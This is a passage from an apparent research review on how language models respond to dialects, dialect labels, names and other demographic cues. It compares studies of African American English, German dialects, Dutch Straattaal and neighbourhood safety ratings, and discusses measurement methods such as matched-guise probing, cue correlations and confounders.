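To separate the two cues, researchers need a design like the table at the start of this section, with prompts in place of texts. They could ask a model for advice on a wedding gift in English and in Spanish, naming Mexico, Spain or no country in each language, for six prompts in all. If the answers for Mexico are the same in both languages, they depend on the country label rather than the language. If the Spanish prompt with no country gets the same answer as the one that names Spain, the model is probably treating Spanish speakers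 as Spaniards by default, which would be wrong for most of them.

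## Dialect compared with the dialect's name

Rewriting a prompt in another variety of the same language changes it less than translating it into a different language. Many words stay the same, and the meaning can stay almost identical. The variety also usually has a name, which a researcher can put in the prompt instead. Researchers can therefore test whether a model treats someone who writes in a dialect the same way as someone the prompt only describes as a dialect speaker. Studies since 2024 have reached opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how they posed the question.

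### From recorded voices to prompts

In the matched-guise technique, which sociolinguists have used since 1960, listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence or honesty. Because the message doesn't change, a difference in the ratings must come from the way of speaking. People also act on such impressions. In one housing study, callers who sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get an appointment in mostly White areas than in mostly Black or Mexican American ones.

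Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) cite that study in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* and adapt the technique to text, calling their method matched-guise probing. They take a tweet in African American English (AAE), such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a version in standard American English ("I am so happy…"). They put each into a separate prompt that asks what the writer is like, and record the probability the model gives to each adjective on a list. The prompts never mention race.

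The score for an adjective t is:

score(t) = average over message pairs of ln [ P(t after the AAE text) / P(t after the standard text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.001 after the standard one, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average links the adjective to AAE, and a negative one links it to standard English.

A single score is hard to interpret because, after a tweet full of slang, a model might give more probability to slang and less to every adjective on the list, good or bad. Something like this may have happened in *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025), where the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 linked the vast majority of traits to standard English. The ranking of the adjectives is more informative, because a shift that affects all of them equally leaves it unchanged.

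Hofmann and colleagues also compared tweets that did not match in meaning. This comparison is closer to real use, where dialect and topic go together, but it can't separate their effects. The results were similar for matched and unmatched tweets, so the researchers mostly report them together.

### African American English in twelve models

The 2024 study tested 12 models from five families: the older GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies (1933, 1951 and 1969) of the traits Americans attributed to ethnic groups, and from a 2012 follow-up. To compare dialect with a label, Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models directly about African Americans.

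| Who or what was asked | Five strongest traits |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race stated | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race stated | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
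| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The models' trait lists for AAE agreed most with the human list from 1933 and less with each later one, with agreement almost at chance level for 2012. The models' AAE lists were also more negative than any of the human lists, partly because they left out "musical" and "religious". In all five model families, the lists for stated race were more favourable than those for AAE. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the five strongest traits were all positive for the label and all negative for the dialect.

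GPT-2 fits this pattern less well. Its list for stated race is also negative, and "dirty" comes first on both of its lists. The contrast between harsh associations with the dialect and mild ones with the label therefore depends partly on the model.

Asked to make decisions, the models then assigned AAE writers less prestigious jobs than writers of standard English and convicted them more often. They also chose the death penalty more often when a defendant in a hypothetical first-degree murder case gave a statement in AAE. Because these comparisons are between AAE and standard English, they show how dialect affects decisions but not whether stating a person's race would have a smaller effect.

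Hofmann and colleagues report that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing adequately explains the stereotypes that models associate with AAE. They tested eight features of AAE one at a time, including "be" for habitual actions ("they be feelin") and "finna" for something about to happen. Each feature produced stereotyped associations, though to very different degrees, and texts with more of the features produced stronger ones.

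They also concluded that training on human feedback widens the gap, because it teaches a model to avoid open racism but doesn't change its reaction to dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ from GPT-2 in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. Barnhart and colleagues tested that effect more directly by training Llama 3 8B with three preference-training methods. The training changed the model's associations with racial labels more than its associations with AAE, which barely changed.

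It's also unclear whether feedback training would push consistently against dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models, which score a model's answers during such training. Each scored the same correct answer to the same problem, worded once in standard English and once in AAE. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores. On average, scores were higher for standard English on programming problems and for AAE on logic and planning, but the differences were small.

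### Labels that drew worse reactions

Barnhart and colleagues also used Hofmann's method with racial terms such as "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets. In every model they compared, the five traits most strongly linked to African Americans were unfavourable on average. This contradicts the mild reaction to stated race in GPT-4, but the measurement is noisy because it relies on a handful of racial terms rather than thousands of tweets, so the choice of term can change the result a lot. Barnhart and colleagues call the measure high-variance.

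Averaging the five strongest traits also hides part of the pattern. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. To get a steadier measure of the reaction to stated race, Barnhart and colleagues gave a version of Llama that can process images the same standard English texts with photographs of Black or White people. That model associated the extreme traits, good and bad, with the White faces. A photograph isn't the same cue as the word "Black", so this result is not conclusive about the word's effect.

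The clearest evidence that dialect labels can have more than mild effects comes from Germany, where more than 40 percent of people speak a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts about two writers. Some prompts say that one "writes in standard German" and the other in a dialect such as Alemannic. Others give a passage by each writer instead. The passages come from 350 Wikipedia articles in seven varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

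The model then receives ten adjectives and assigns each to Writer A or Writer B. For education, five adjectives mean educated and five mean uneducated, and the score is:

bias = (share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated") + (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated") − 1

If each writer receives five adjectives and four of each writer's five fit the stereotype, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Random assignment gives 0 on average, and a perfectly stereotyped assignment gives 1. In a second task, the model writes short profiles of the two people and recommends, for example, which of them should visit the stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit the stall hiring farmworkers.

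Bui and colleagues tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini. All ten showed significant bias in both conditions, but more when given the dialect's name than when given the dialect itself. Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly, the one favourable stereotype in the set, but in the adjective task the models assigned them the unfriendly words. Another trait, "rural", has some basis in fact, since dialect speakers are more common outside cities, but "uneducated" and "careless" are harder to excuse in this way.

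### Dutch street language

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) studies Straattaal, a variety that young people in Dutch cities developed from contact between Dutch and several migrant languages. The Straattaal word *doekoe*, for example, means money and comes from Sranan, a language of Suriname. The researchers gave seven models 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents and had them assign each word to one of two first names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. The score runs from −1 to 1, as in the German study, and is positive when the models assign Straattaal words to names associated with migration.

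Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, four other models scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Stating which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background raised the score by 0.36 on average.

Oldenhof and colleagues gave a version of this task to 40 Dutch speakers, who scored 0.84 on average and for whom the labels made no difference. One explanation is that people recognised Straattaal immediately, while the models were less certain of the dialect until the prompt named it. But the models' scores fell by 0.08 when the researchers counted only words that a model could define correctly. If uncertainty about the words had been lowering the scores, they should have risen. The models may partly be matching foreign-looking words with foreign-looking names, which doesn't require knowing what Straattaal is.

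The models also rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on scales from 0 to 100, as people had done. The table shows how much more strongly each rating linked Straattaal than standard Dutch to the attribute at the top of the column.

| | Migration background | Low social class | Negative overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 36 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
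| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 52 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2 | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | −18 | −10 | −10 |

Qwen reversed the stereotype on five of the six scales, including age and gender, which the table leaves out. This exception is weaker than it looks because it probably comes from the third of the prompts that told the models to answer as a Straattaal user. Qwen's answers were roughly neutral on the rest, including the third that told the models to answer as a non-user. The table averages over all the prompts.

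The same averaging affects the last column for every model. All seven models rated Straattaal more positively than standard Dutch when they answered as users of it, and their ratings as users and non-users differed by about 68 points. Llama and GPT-5.1 may therefore seem more tolerant than the Dutch participants only because they gave a third of their answers as Straattaal users.

### Two texts in one prompt

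The German tests and the Dutch word task showed the model both varieties at once, while the Dutch rating task asked about each variety separately. Hofmann and colleagues ran their prompts one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this difference in setup matters. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard English version of the same intent, and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, alone or next to its counterpart, and with or without being told which dialect it was in.

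Their main measure is Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard version scores 0.3 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5, which counts as a medium effect.

When the models rated unlabelled tweets one at a time, they modestly favoured standard English on nearly every trait. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for being articulate in all three models, and below 0.2 for determination. The gaps grew when the models rated tweets side by side. DeepSeek's average effect size (d) rose by 52 percent, and d exceeded 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits. The average absolute difference between the ratings also increased, so the rise in d doesn't only reflect more consistent differences. Other versions of Llama showed weaker side-by-side effects than Llama-3.1-8B, so the amplification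 isn't universal.

The effect of the label depended on the format. When tweets were rated alone, Llama and DeepSeek showed less bias with the label than without it, as Hofmann and colleagues would have predicted. When tweets were rated side by side, the label increased the bias in DeepSeek and GPT-4.0-mini. Kondapally and colleagues write in their discussion that stating the dialect intensifies bias "across all models and traits", but their results for single tweets contradict this.

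### Why the studies disagree

With the Kondapally results split by format, the studies line up as follows.

| Study | Variety | What the label names | Format | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | AAE | Race | One at a time | More favourable traits than for AAE text |
| Barnhart and colleagues | AAE | Race | One at a time | Unfavourable traits |
| Kondapally and colleagues | AAE | Dialect | One at a time | Less bias in two of three models |
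| Kondapally and colleagues | AAE | Dialect | Side by side | More bias in two of three models |
| Bui and colleagues | German dialects | Dialect | Side by side | More bias |
| Oldenhof and colleagues | Straattaal | Variety and ethnic background | Side by side | More bias in models, none in people |

Format explains more of this than language does. Labels increased bias in all three side-by-side tests, in English, German and Dutch. Kondapally and colleagues got both results from the same English tweets, and also from the same version of DeepSeek, so neither language nor model generation can be the whole explanation.

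A comparison would make a label matter more because it can force the model to choose using the label alone. In the German naming condition, the two writers differ only in the name of their variety. A model that must assign "sloppy" and "organised" to them can use only that name, and it can't answer that the names are irrelevant. With a pair of passages, the model can also base its choice on rhythm, vocabulary and topic, and some of these may add noise. The forced choice isn't the only cause, though, because Kondapally's models were free to give both tweets the same rating.

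Barnhart's result for stated race is the only one that format can't explain, because it came from prompts run one at a time, like Hofmann's. Differences between the models are the likelier reason. Barnhart and colleagues began with versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both small open models, that had no preference training, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extensively on human feedback. GPT-2, which had no such training, also responded negatively to the label.

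These studies also don't separate the effect of the label's meaning from their other differences. "Black" names a race, "writes in Alemannic German dialect" names a way of writing and at most suggests a region, and "African American Vernacular English" names a way of writing and contains the name of a group. Developers have probably worked harder to prevent insulting answers about Black people than about people who write in Alemannic, so the safeguards would be weaker for a German label than for an American one. Testing this would take one set of tweets with four versions of the prompt: no label, "the writer is Black", "the writer uses African American English", and both, each alone and side by side.

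The studies also define bias differently. A high score in the Dutch word task shows that a model connects Straattaal with people of migrant background, among whom the variety originated. This report calls that inference. A high score in the American and German tests shows that a model attributes bad qualities to a writer, which is a stereotype association. An increase of 0.36 in the Dutch score is therefore not comparable with an increase in the American or German scores, and only the stereotype association is unfair to the writer in itself.

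Side-by-side tests resemble some real uses, such as ranking job applicants, but two applicants never submit the same letter in two dialects. Advice to a single user is closer to the one-at-a-time format. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that markers of identity in a user's wording changed models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Wording also reflects things like age and education, so these changes may not come from dialect itself.

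### Detecting a dialect

The trait tests record only outputs. Behind the same harsh answer there could be three different processes. The model might detect that the text is in AAE and react to that. It might go further and infer that the writer is Black. Or it might simply read the text less accurately and rate the writer poorly for that reason. These can happen together, but they predict different results:

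| If the model… | Probe for dialect | Probe trained on stated race | Accuracy on problems in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| detects the dialect | Succeeds | No change | No change |
| infers that the writer is Black | Succeeds | Moves towards "Black" | No change |
| reads the text less accurately | May succeed | No change | Falls |

Elle has the best evidence on detection and accuracy. It gave nine instruction-tuned models 1,200 reasoning problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in standard English and in AAE. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Elle then trained a classifier on each model's hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer. The classifier told the two versions apart with 99.0 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

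This result is not very surprising on its own. A dialect consists of its words and grammar, so a classifier that only counted words would probably do nearly as well, which was Garg's objection to probes for user traits. The location makes the result more informative, because the state at the answer has to receive the dialect from earlier tokens through attention. The information is therefore still present when the model answers, though the answer may not depend on it.

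### Tokenization as a rival explanation

A model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and developers build it from a large sample of mostly standard text. "Building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" may become "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Elle found that AAE tweets needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. If the tokenizer cuts dialect into unusual pieces, those pieces could lower the model's accuracy and let a probe detect the dialect, even if the model has learned nothing about the dialect or its speakers.

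To test the effect of tokenization, Elle split every text into single characters and ran the same models on them with unchanged weights. The accuracy gap between standard English and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four, which looks like chance. The probe still separated the dialects with 86.4 to 99.6 percent accuracy, and the largest drop was in the smallest Gemma. The way the tokenizer splits words therefore doesn't explain most of what the probe detects.

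Splitting text into characters removes the unusual tokens but not the unusual spelling, so "buildin'" still lacks its "g" and "finna" is unchanged. Text split this way was also rare in training, which may affect results for both versions in ways that are hard to predict. And the test changes tokenization only when the model runs. A tokenizer that split dialect badly throughout training could already have affected the weights, which is consistent with Elle's conclusion that every stage adds to the gap.

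Non-standard varieties of English don't always take more tokens than standard English. When a program converted a set of standard English texts into five other varieties, the Appalachian, African American and Chicano English versions took more tokens than the originals, while the Indian and Singaporean English versions took fewer.

### Reading a dialect less well

The evidence that models perform worse on AAE is stronger than the evidence on tokens. Eight models answered fewer problems correctly in AAE than in standard English, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1 to 88.0 percent with reasoning, and Llama 8B fell from 55.9 to 50.2 percent.

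Models also predict AAE text less well. Nine base models had an average prediction loss about 0.56 higher per token on the AAE versions, which means they gave each token roughly 1.75 times less probability. Simple damage to the text doesn't explain the lower accuracy. When Elle randomly replaced, dropped or inserted letters, changed capitals or translated the problems, accuracy fell by 0.04 to 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for AAE. Yet the AAE versions stayed closest to the standard ones in the model's final layer. An embedding model, which turns a text into one vector for its meaning, also gave AAE tweets and their standard versions a similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. So the models capture most of the meaning but still lose some accuracy, and overall similarity between internal states is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right.

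When Kondapally's models rated the content of tweets rather than their writers, the gaps between the two versions of each tweet were largest for the traits "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", and smallest for "determined". A model that had slightly more difficulty reading AAE, or that judged it against standard grammar, would produce this order without any belief about Black people. This explanation works less well for "rude", "aggressive" and death sentences. Researchers could measure how much comprehension contributes by having the model paraphrase each tweet first, then comparing ratings only for tweets it paraphrased correctly in both versions.

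### Inferring a group from a dialect

None of these experiments shows that a model that reads AAE represents its writer as Black. Elle's classifier learned to tell two dialects apart without any labels for race. Some of the behavioural results are even evidence against the simplest version of the inference. AAE text drew "suspicious" and "aggressive" from GPT-4. If GPT-4 had turned the dialect into the label "Black" and then used what it associates with that label, the text should have drawn weaker versions of "passionate" and "intelligent". Either GPT-4 associates the bad traits with the dialect directly, or it does infer the group, and human-feedback training suppresses the bad traits only when the prompt names the group.

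The German results make it plausible that models associate non-standard writing with low status directly, without first associating it with race. Bavarian and Low German speakers are not a racial minority, and the models still called them uneducated. But Hofmann's controls suggest that dialect in general doesn't explain the reaction to AAE, and the Dutch models connected Straattaal words with names like Mohamed without being told which dialect the words came from.

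A probe could test whether the model infers race from AAE and then applies a stereotype, or links the dialect to the stereotype directly, in the way that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested names. A researcher would train a classifier on users who state their race, include a class for "no information", and apply it to AAE and standard versions of the same tweets. The researcher would then erase the race direction while the model reads the AAE version. If "lazy" and "ignorant" lose their extra probability, the stereotype depends on the inferred group. If they keep it, the model is reacting to the dialect itself, and removing race from its internal state would leave the prejudice in place.

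## Replacing one cue with another in the same prompt

Most tests of how language models treat a group use a single cue. One researcher gives simulated Black users names such as Tyrone, another has them write in African American English, and a third has them state their race. All three describe the result as the model's response to Black users, but the dialect studies suggest that these cues often aren't interchangeable. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the request the same, swapping one cue for another and comparing the answers.

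*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, replaces one cue with another across 14.8 million prompts to study race and gender in the United States. The researchers started from 501 requests for advice. One mentions two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. Others ask what salary to request for a job offer, or whether an employer is breaking the law by not paying overtime. The researchers recombined symptoms, questions, job profiles, legal situations and cities to produce 14,440 requests, 4,440 about health and 5,000 each about salary and law. The right answer should never depend on the user's race or gender, so they treated any difference between groups as bias.

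| Cue | How the prompt carries it | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| First name | A memory note with the user's name | 200 names from each of three lists |
| Dialect | The request itself, rewritten in AAE | One translation per request |
| Chat history | An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group | 200 conversations from each of two collections |
| Stated label | A memory note such as "User is a Black male" | 23 wordings |

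The label is a direct cue and the other three are indirect. GPT-5 nano wrote the AAE versions, and a native speaker checked all 546 text components used in them and corrected two. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 then answered salary questions with a dollar amount and all other questions with yes or no.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Campbell and Fiske proposed two checks for it in 1959. Two different measures of anxiety should agree (convergent validity), and a measure of anxiety should not agree closely with a measure of something unrelated, even if both are questionnaires (discriminant validity). If two questionnaires about unrelated traits agree better than a questionnaire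 and an interview about the same trait, the scores mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

Here the thing to measure is a model's response to a racial group. If the cues are valid, a typically Black name and the label "Black" should change the answers in similar ways, while a typically Black and a typically White name should change them differently. Tonneau and colleagues measured the change for each request separately:

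shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

Each cue then has a list of thousands of shifts, one per request. The Pearson correlation between two lists is close to 1 if both cues raise the answers to the same requests and lower the answers to the same others. The average over the three models uses a method that favours values near 1 (0.50 and 0.99 average to 0.92), so it can be high even if the two cues agree only weakly in one model.

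| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, two collections of chat histories | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, chat history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, different types of cue, overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White, same cue | 0.98 |

The 0.99 correlation between results from the three name lists is weak evidence of convergent validity, even though the lists have few names in common. The shifts for typically Black and typically White names also correlate at about 0.99, so the agreement between lists can't come mainly from race. It more likely comes from the memory note, which has the same wording for every user and changes the answer whichever name it contains.

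This is why the last two rows matter most. Changing the type of cue alters the pattern of answers much more than changing the race does, and a valid measure of race would do the opposite. Labels separate the races best, but even their correlation between Black and White is 0.89, higher than the 0.84 between names and labels for the same race. The two overall averages aren't quite comparable, because 0.66 includes dialect and 0.98 can't. The study's only White version of dialect is the standard English request, which is also the no-cue baseline.

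In a study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly found that putting any chat history before a question changed a model's advice far more than changing the writer's group did.

All the correlations are probably too high, because every shift subtracts the same no-cue answer. If that answer happens to be unusually low for one request, all the cues seem to raise it. Even if the answers under cue A, under cue B and without a cue all varied at random around the same value, independently and equally widely, the two lists of shifts would correlate at 0.5. Tonneau and colleagues ran each no-cue request three times on the open models and once on GPT-5.2, but averaged the answers for names over many names, so much of the noise in a name's shift comes from the shared baseline. Dialect shifts are noisier because each request has only one translation, and this noise lowers their correlation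 with everything else. The 0.49 for dialect may therefore reflect a little agreement or almost none.

### The same pattern at different levels

Models can treat races unequally even when the correlation between races is 0.98, because a gap that is the same for every request doesn't affect the correlation. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in the percentage of "yes, see a doctor" answers.

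| Request | Black names | White names | Black label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | +10 | +6 | +4 |
| Tremors | +2 | −2 | +6 |
| Bruising | −4 | −8 | −2 |
| Insomnia | +8 | +4 | +4 |

The two columns for names have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the model tells users with Black names to see a doctor 4 percentage points more often on every request. Black names and the Black label both raise the average, but the correlation between them is only 0.67.

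To look for such gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue, task and model. Most ratios were within a few percent of 1, but whether they were above or below 1 depended on the cue. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 was 4 percent less likely to answer yes to Black users than to White users under one cue, and 2 percent more likely under another. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave opposite results for race, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true for gender.

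Using only one cue would have led to a different conclusion about race from the majority of cues in 32 percent of cases, and about gender in 23 percent. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, and names rarely did. But three of the seven or eight cues in each vote were lists of names, which agreed almost perfectly with one another, so names were more likely to match the majority.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, labels and chat histories on 1,666 questions in seven models and found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. These are correlations between the answers themselves instead of the shifts the cues caused, so most of the agreement comes from the questions. For example, a model recommends a higher salary for a senior engineer than for a cashier whichever cue it gets about the user, and the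 correlations for salaries were above 0.98.

Despite this high agreement, the cues led to different findings about groups. For each cue, Weeber and colleagues checked 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. Results differed significantly between groups in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in 20 when it was a label in the user's message, and in nine when it was a real chat history. Another cue produced the same differences in only two of those nine. On some tasks, results tended to be higher for Black users than for White users after chat histories and lower after labels.

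Part of this depends on where the cue appears. Cues in the user's message had stronger effects than cues in the system prompt, possibly because they come later and because a user who mentions their race seems to want an answer that takes it into account. Position may also have affected Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's GPT-5 test, where the two cues appeared in different places. For the chat histories, Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so some of the nine differences may come from what those few people talked about.

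### Signal strength and wording

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The first is signal strength, or how strongly a cue suggests the group to the model. They measured this by giving the models the same prompts and asking whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

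| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name, by list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat history, by collection | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Llama and OLMo labelled nearly everyone White unless the prompt specified another race. So an auditor who uses names to study how Llama treats Black users is mostly studying users whom Llama would label White if asked. This doesn't contradict the finding that probes ordered names almost perfectly by race, because a name can move the internal state towards "Black" without moving it far enough to change the answer.

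The second explanation is that adding a cue also changes other features of the prompt. A typical request had 42 words, or 48 with a name, but 182 or 288 with a chat history, and the added text was more polite and positive. Tonneau and colleagues measured reading difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Requests without a cue averaged about grade 6. Chat histories raised this by about 5 grades, and AAE lowered it by 0.7.

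They then fitted a regression for each model and task:

answer = baseline for this request + a × (model guessed "Black") + b × (cue was meant as Black) + c × grade level

For salary advice, GPT-5.2's guess that the user was Black was associated with $1,239 more, and a cue meant to signal a Black user with $238 more. For Llama's health advice, the figures were 5.0 and 0.4 percentage points. The model's guess had a significant effect in seven of the nine regressions, and in all seven it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal.

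I would put less weight on these significance levels than on the sizes.

In a robustness check, the $1,239 figure is unchanged but no longer significant, presumably because the researchers calculated the uncertainty differently. With further controls for length, sentiment and politeness, the guess had a significant effect in four of the nine regressions. OLMo's guess is also hard to separate from the label, since OLMo almost never answered "Black" unless the prompt stated it.

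Reading grade level was significant in all nine regressions, but in different directions. One extra grade went with $400 more in OLMo's salary advice and $254 less in GPT-5.2's. A chat history that adds five grades would raise OLMo's figure by about $2,000, compared with $150 for the intended race. Reading difficulty is unlikely to be the cause and probably stands in for everything else a long conversation adds, including its topic. The regressions also left most of the variation unexplained, accounting for 4.5 percent of the variation within requests in Llama's health advice and 0.1 percent in its salary advice.

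OLMo's responses to African American English separate the two explanations most clearly. The model never predicted that these users were Black, but it recommended salaries 8 percent lower than for the same requests in standard English. Wording can evidently change a model's answer even when the model doesn't state a guess about the user's race.

Among the requests in AAE, Llama's salary advice was about $11,000 lower when it guessed "Black" than when it guessed "White". Inferred race may not explain all of this gap, because Llama may have guessed "Black" more often for jobs or cities with lower pay. Each request had only one AAE version, so the researchers could not compare the advice for the same request under both guesses.

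### Neighbourhood names and recorded crime

A neighbourhood's name may suggest both who lives there and how much violence the police record there. Recorded violence is then a confounder, a third factor linked to both the group and the answer. Better wording can't remove it, because it is part of the name's ordinary meaning.

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles, on a scale from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its latitude and longitude, or both. Each rating was the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Nguyen and Lin compared these ratings with police records and census data.

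In Chicago, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating to every area when the prompt contained only coordinates. The standard deviation of their ratings across areas was 0.01 to 0.13 points, compared with 0.20 to 1.67 when the prompt gave the area's name. For GPT-4o, it was 0.67 with coordinates and 1.49 with names. Ratings based on names were lower where the police recorded more violent crime. In every model, adding the name also lowered the rating more in areas with a higher share of Black residents.

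Across Chicago's areas, the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate correlate at 0.75, so a model that reacted only to crime would also seem to react to race. If the part of its ratings not explained by crime were unrelated to race, the ratings' correlation with the Black share would be 0.75 times their correlation with crime. The third column of the table gives this estimate, which is approximate because Nguyen and Lin report rank correlations for the ratings.

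| Model | Rating and crime | Expected link to Black share if only crime mattered | Observed link between name effect and Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.51 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.61 |

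Crime alone could produce nearly all of the observed link with race, but the Black share alone would explain less of the link with crime. If GPT-4o-mini reacted only to the Black share, its correlation with crime would be about 0.75 × −0.43, or −0.32. The observed correlation is −0.65.

A regression can estimate the effect of the Black share while holding crime constant, but the overlap makes the estimate less precise. With two predictors that correlate at r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by this factor:

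variance inflation = 1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 2.3

The standard error is about 1.5 times what it would be if crime and race were unrelated, so Chicago's 77 areas give roughly the precision of 34 areas in a city without that correlation. Nguyen and Lin also controlled for household income, which probably reduces the precision further.

After these controls, the effect of the share of Black residents was near zero or slightly positive in six of the seven models. Only GPT-4o still rated areas with more Black residents as less safe than their crime and income would predict. The next table shows the change in rating, in points, for an increase of one standard deviation in the group's share. The last column shows the gap between Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but a high or low share of Hispanic residents.

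| Model | Chicago, Black share | Los Angeles, Hispanic share | Los Angeles, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.03 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.27 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.14 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.33 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | +0.13 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

In Los Angeles, where crime and the Hispanic share are less correlated, every model gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents after the same controls. GPT-4o-mini would rate a neighbourhood that is 78 percent Hispanic 1.14 points lower than one that is 11 percent Hispanic with the same crime and income.

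The Chicago results count against Nguyen and Lin's hypothesis, although the paper treats them as inconclusive. An inflation factor of 2.3 widens the margin of error but doesn't hide a large effect. In four models the confidence intervals for the two cities don't overlap, and those models show no sign in Chicago of a penalty as large as the one in Los Angeles. The two results can both be right, because the cities differ in their groups and in how widely the groups' shares vary. But the evidence for a penalty beyond recorded crime comes mainly from Hispanic neighbourhoods in one city.

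Even there, "beyond crime and income" does not rule out other causes, such as street lighting or how busy an area is at night. The matched pairs control for crime but not income, though they avoid assuming a linear relationship between crime and ratings. Los Angeles had 28 pairs, but Chicago had only eight because few of its areas combine high crime with a low share of Black residents.

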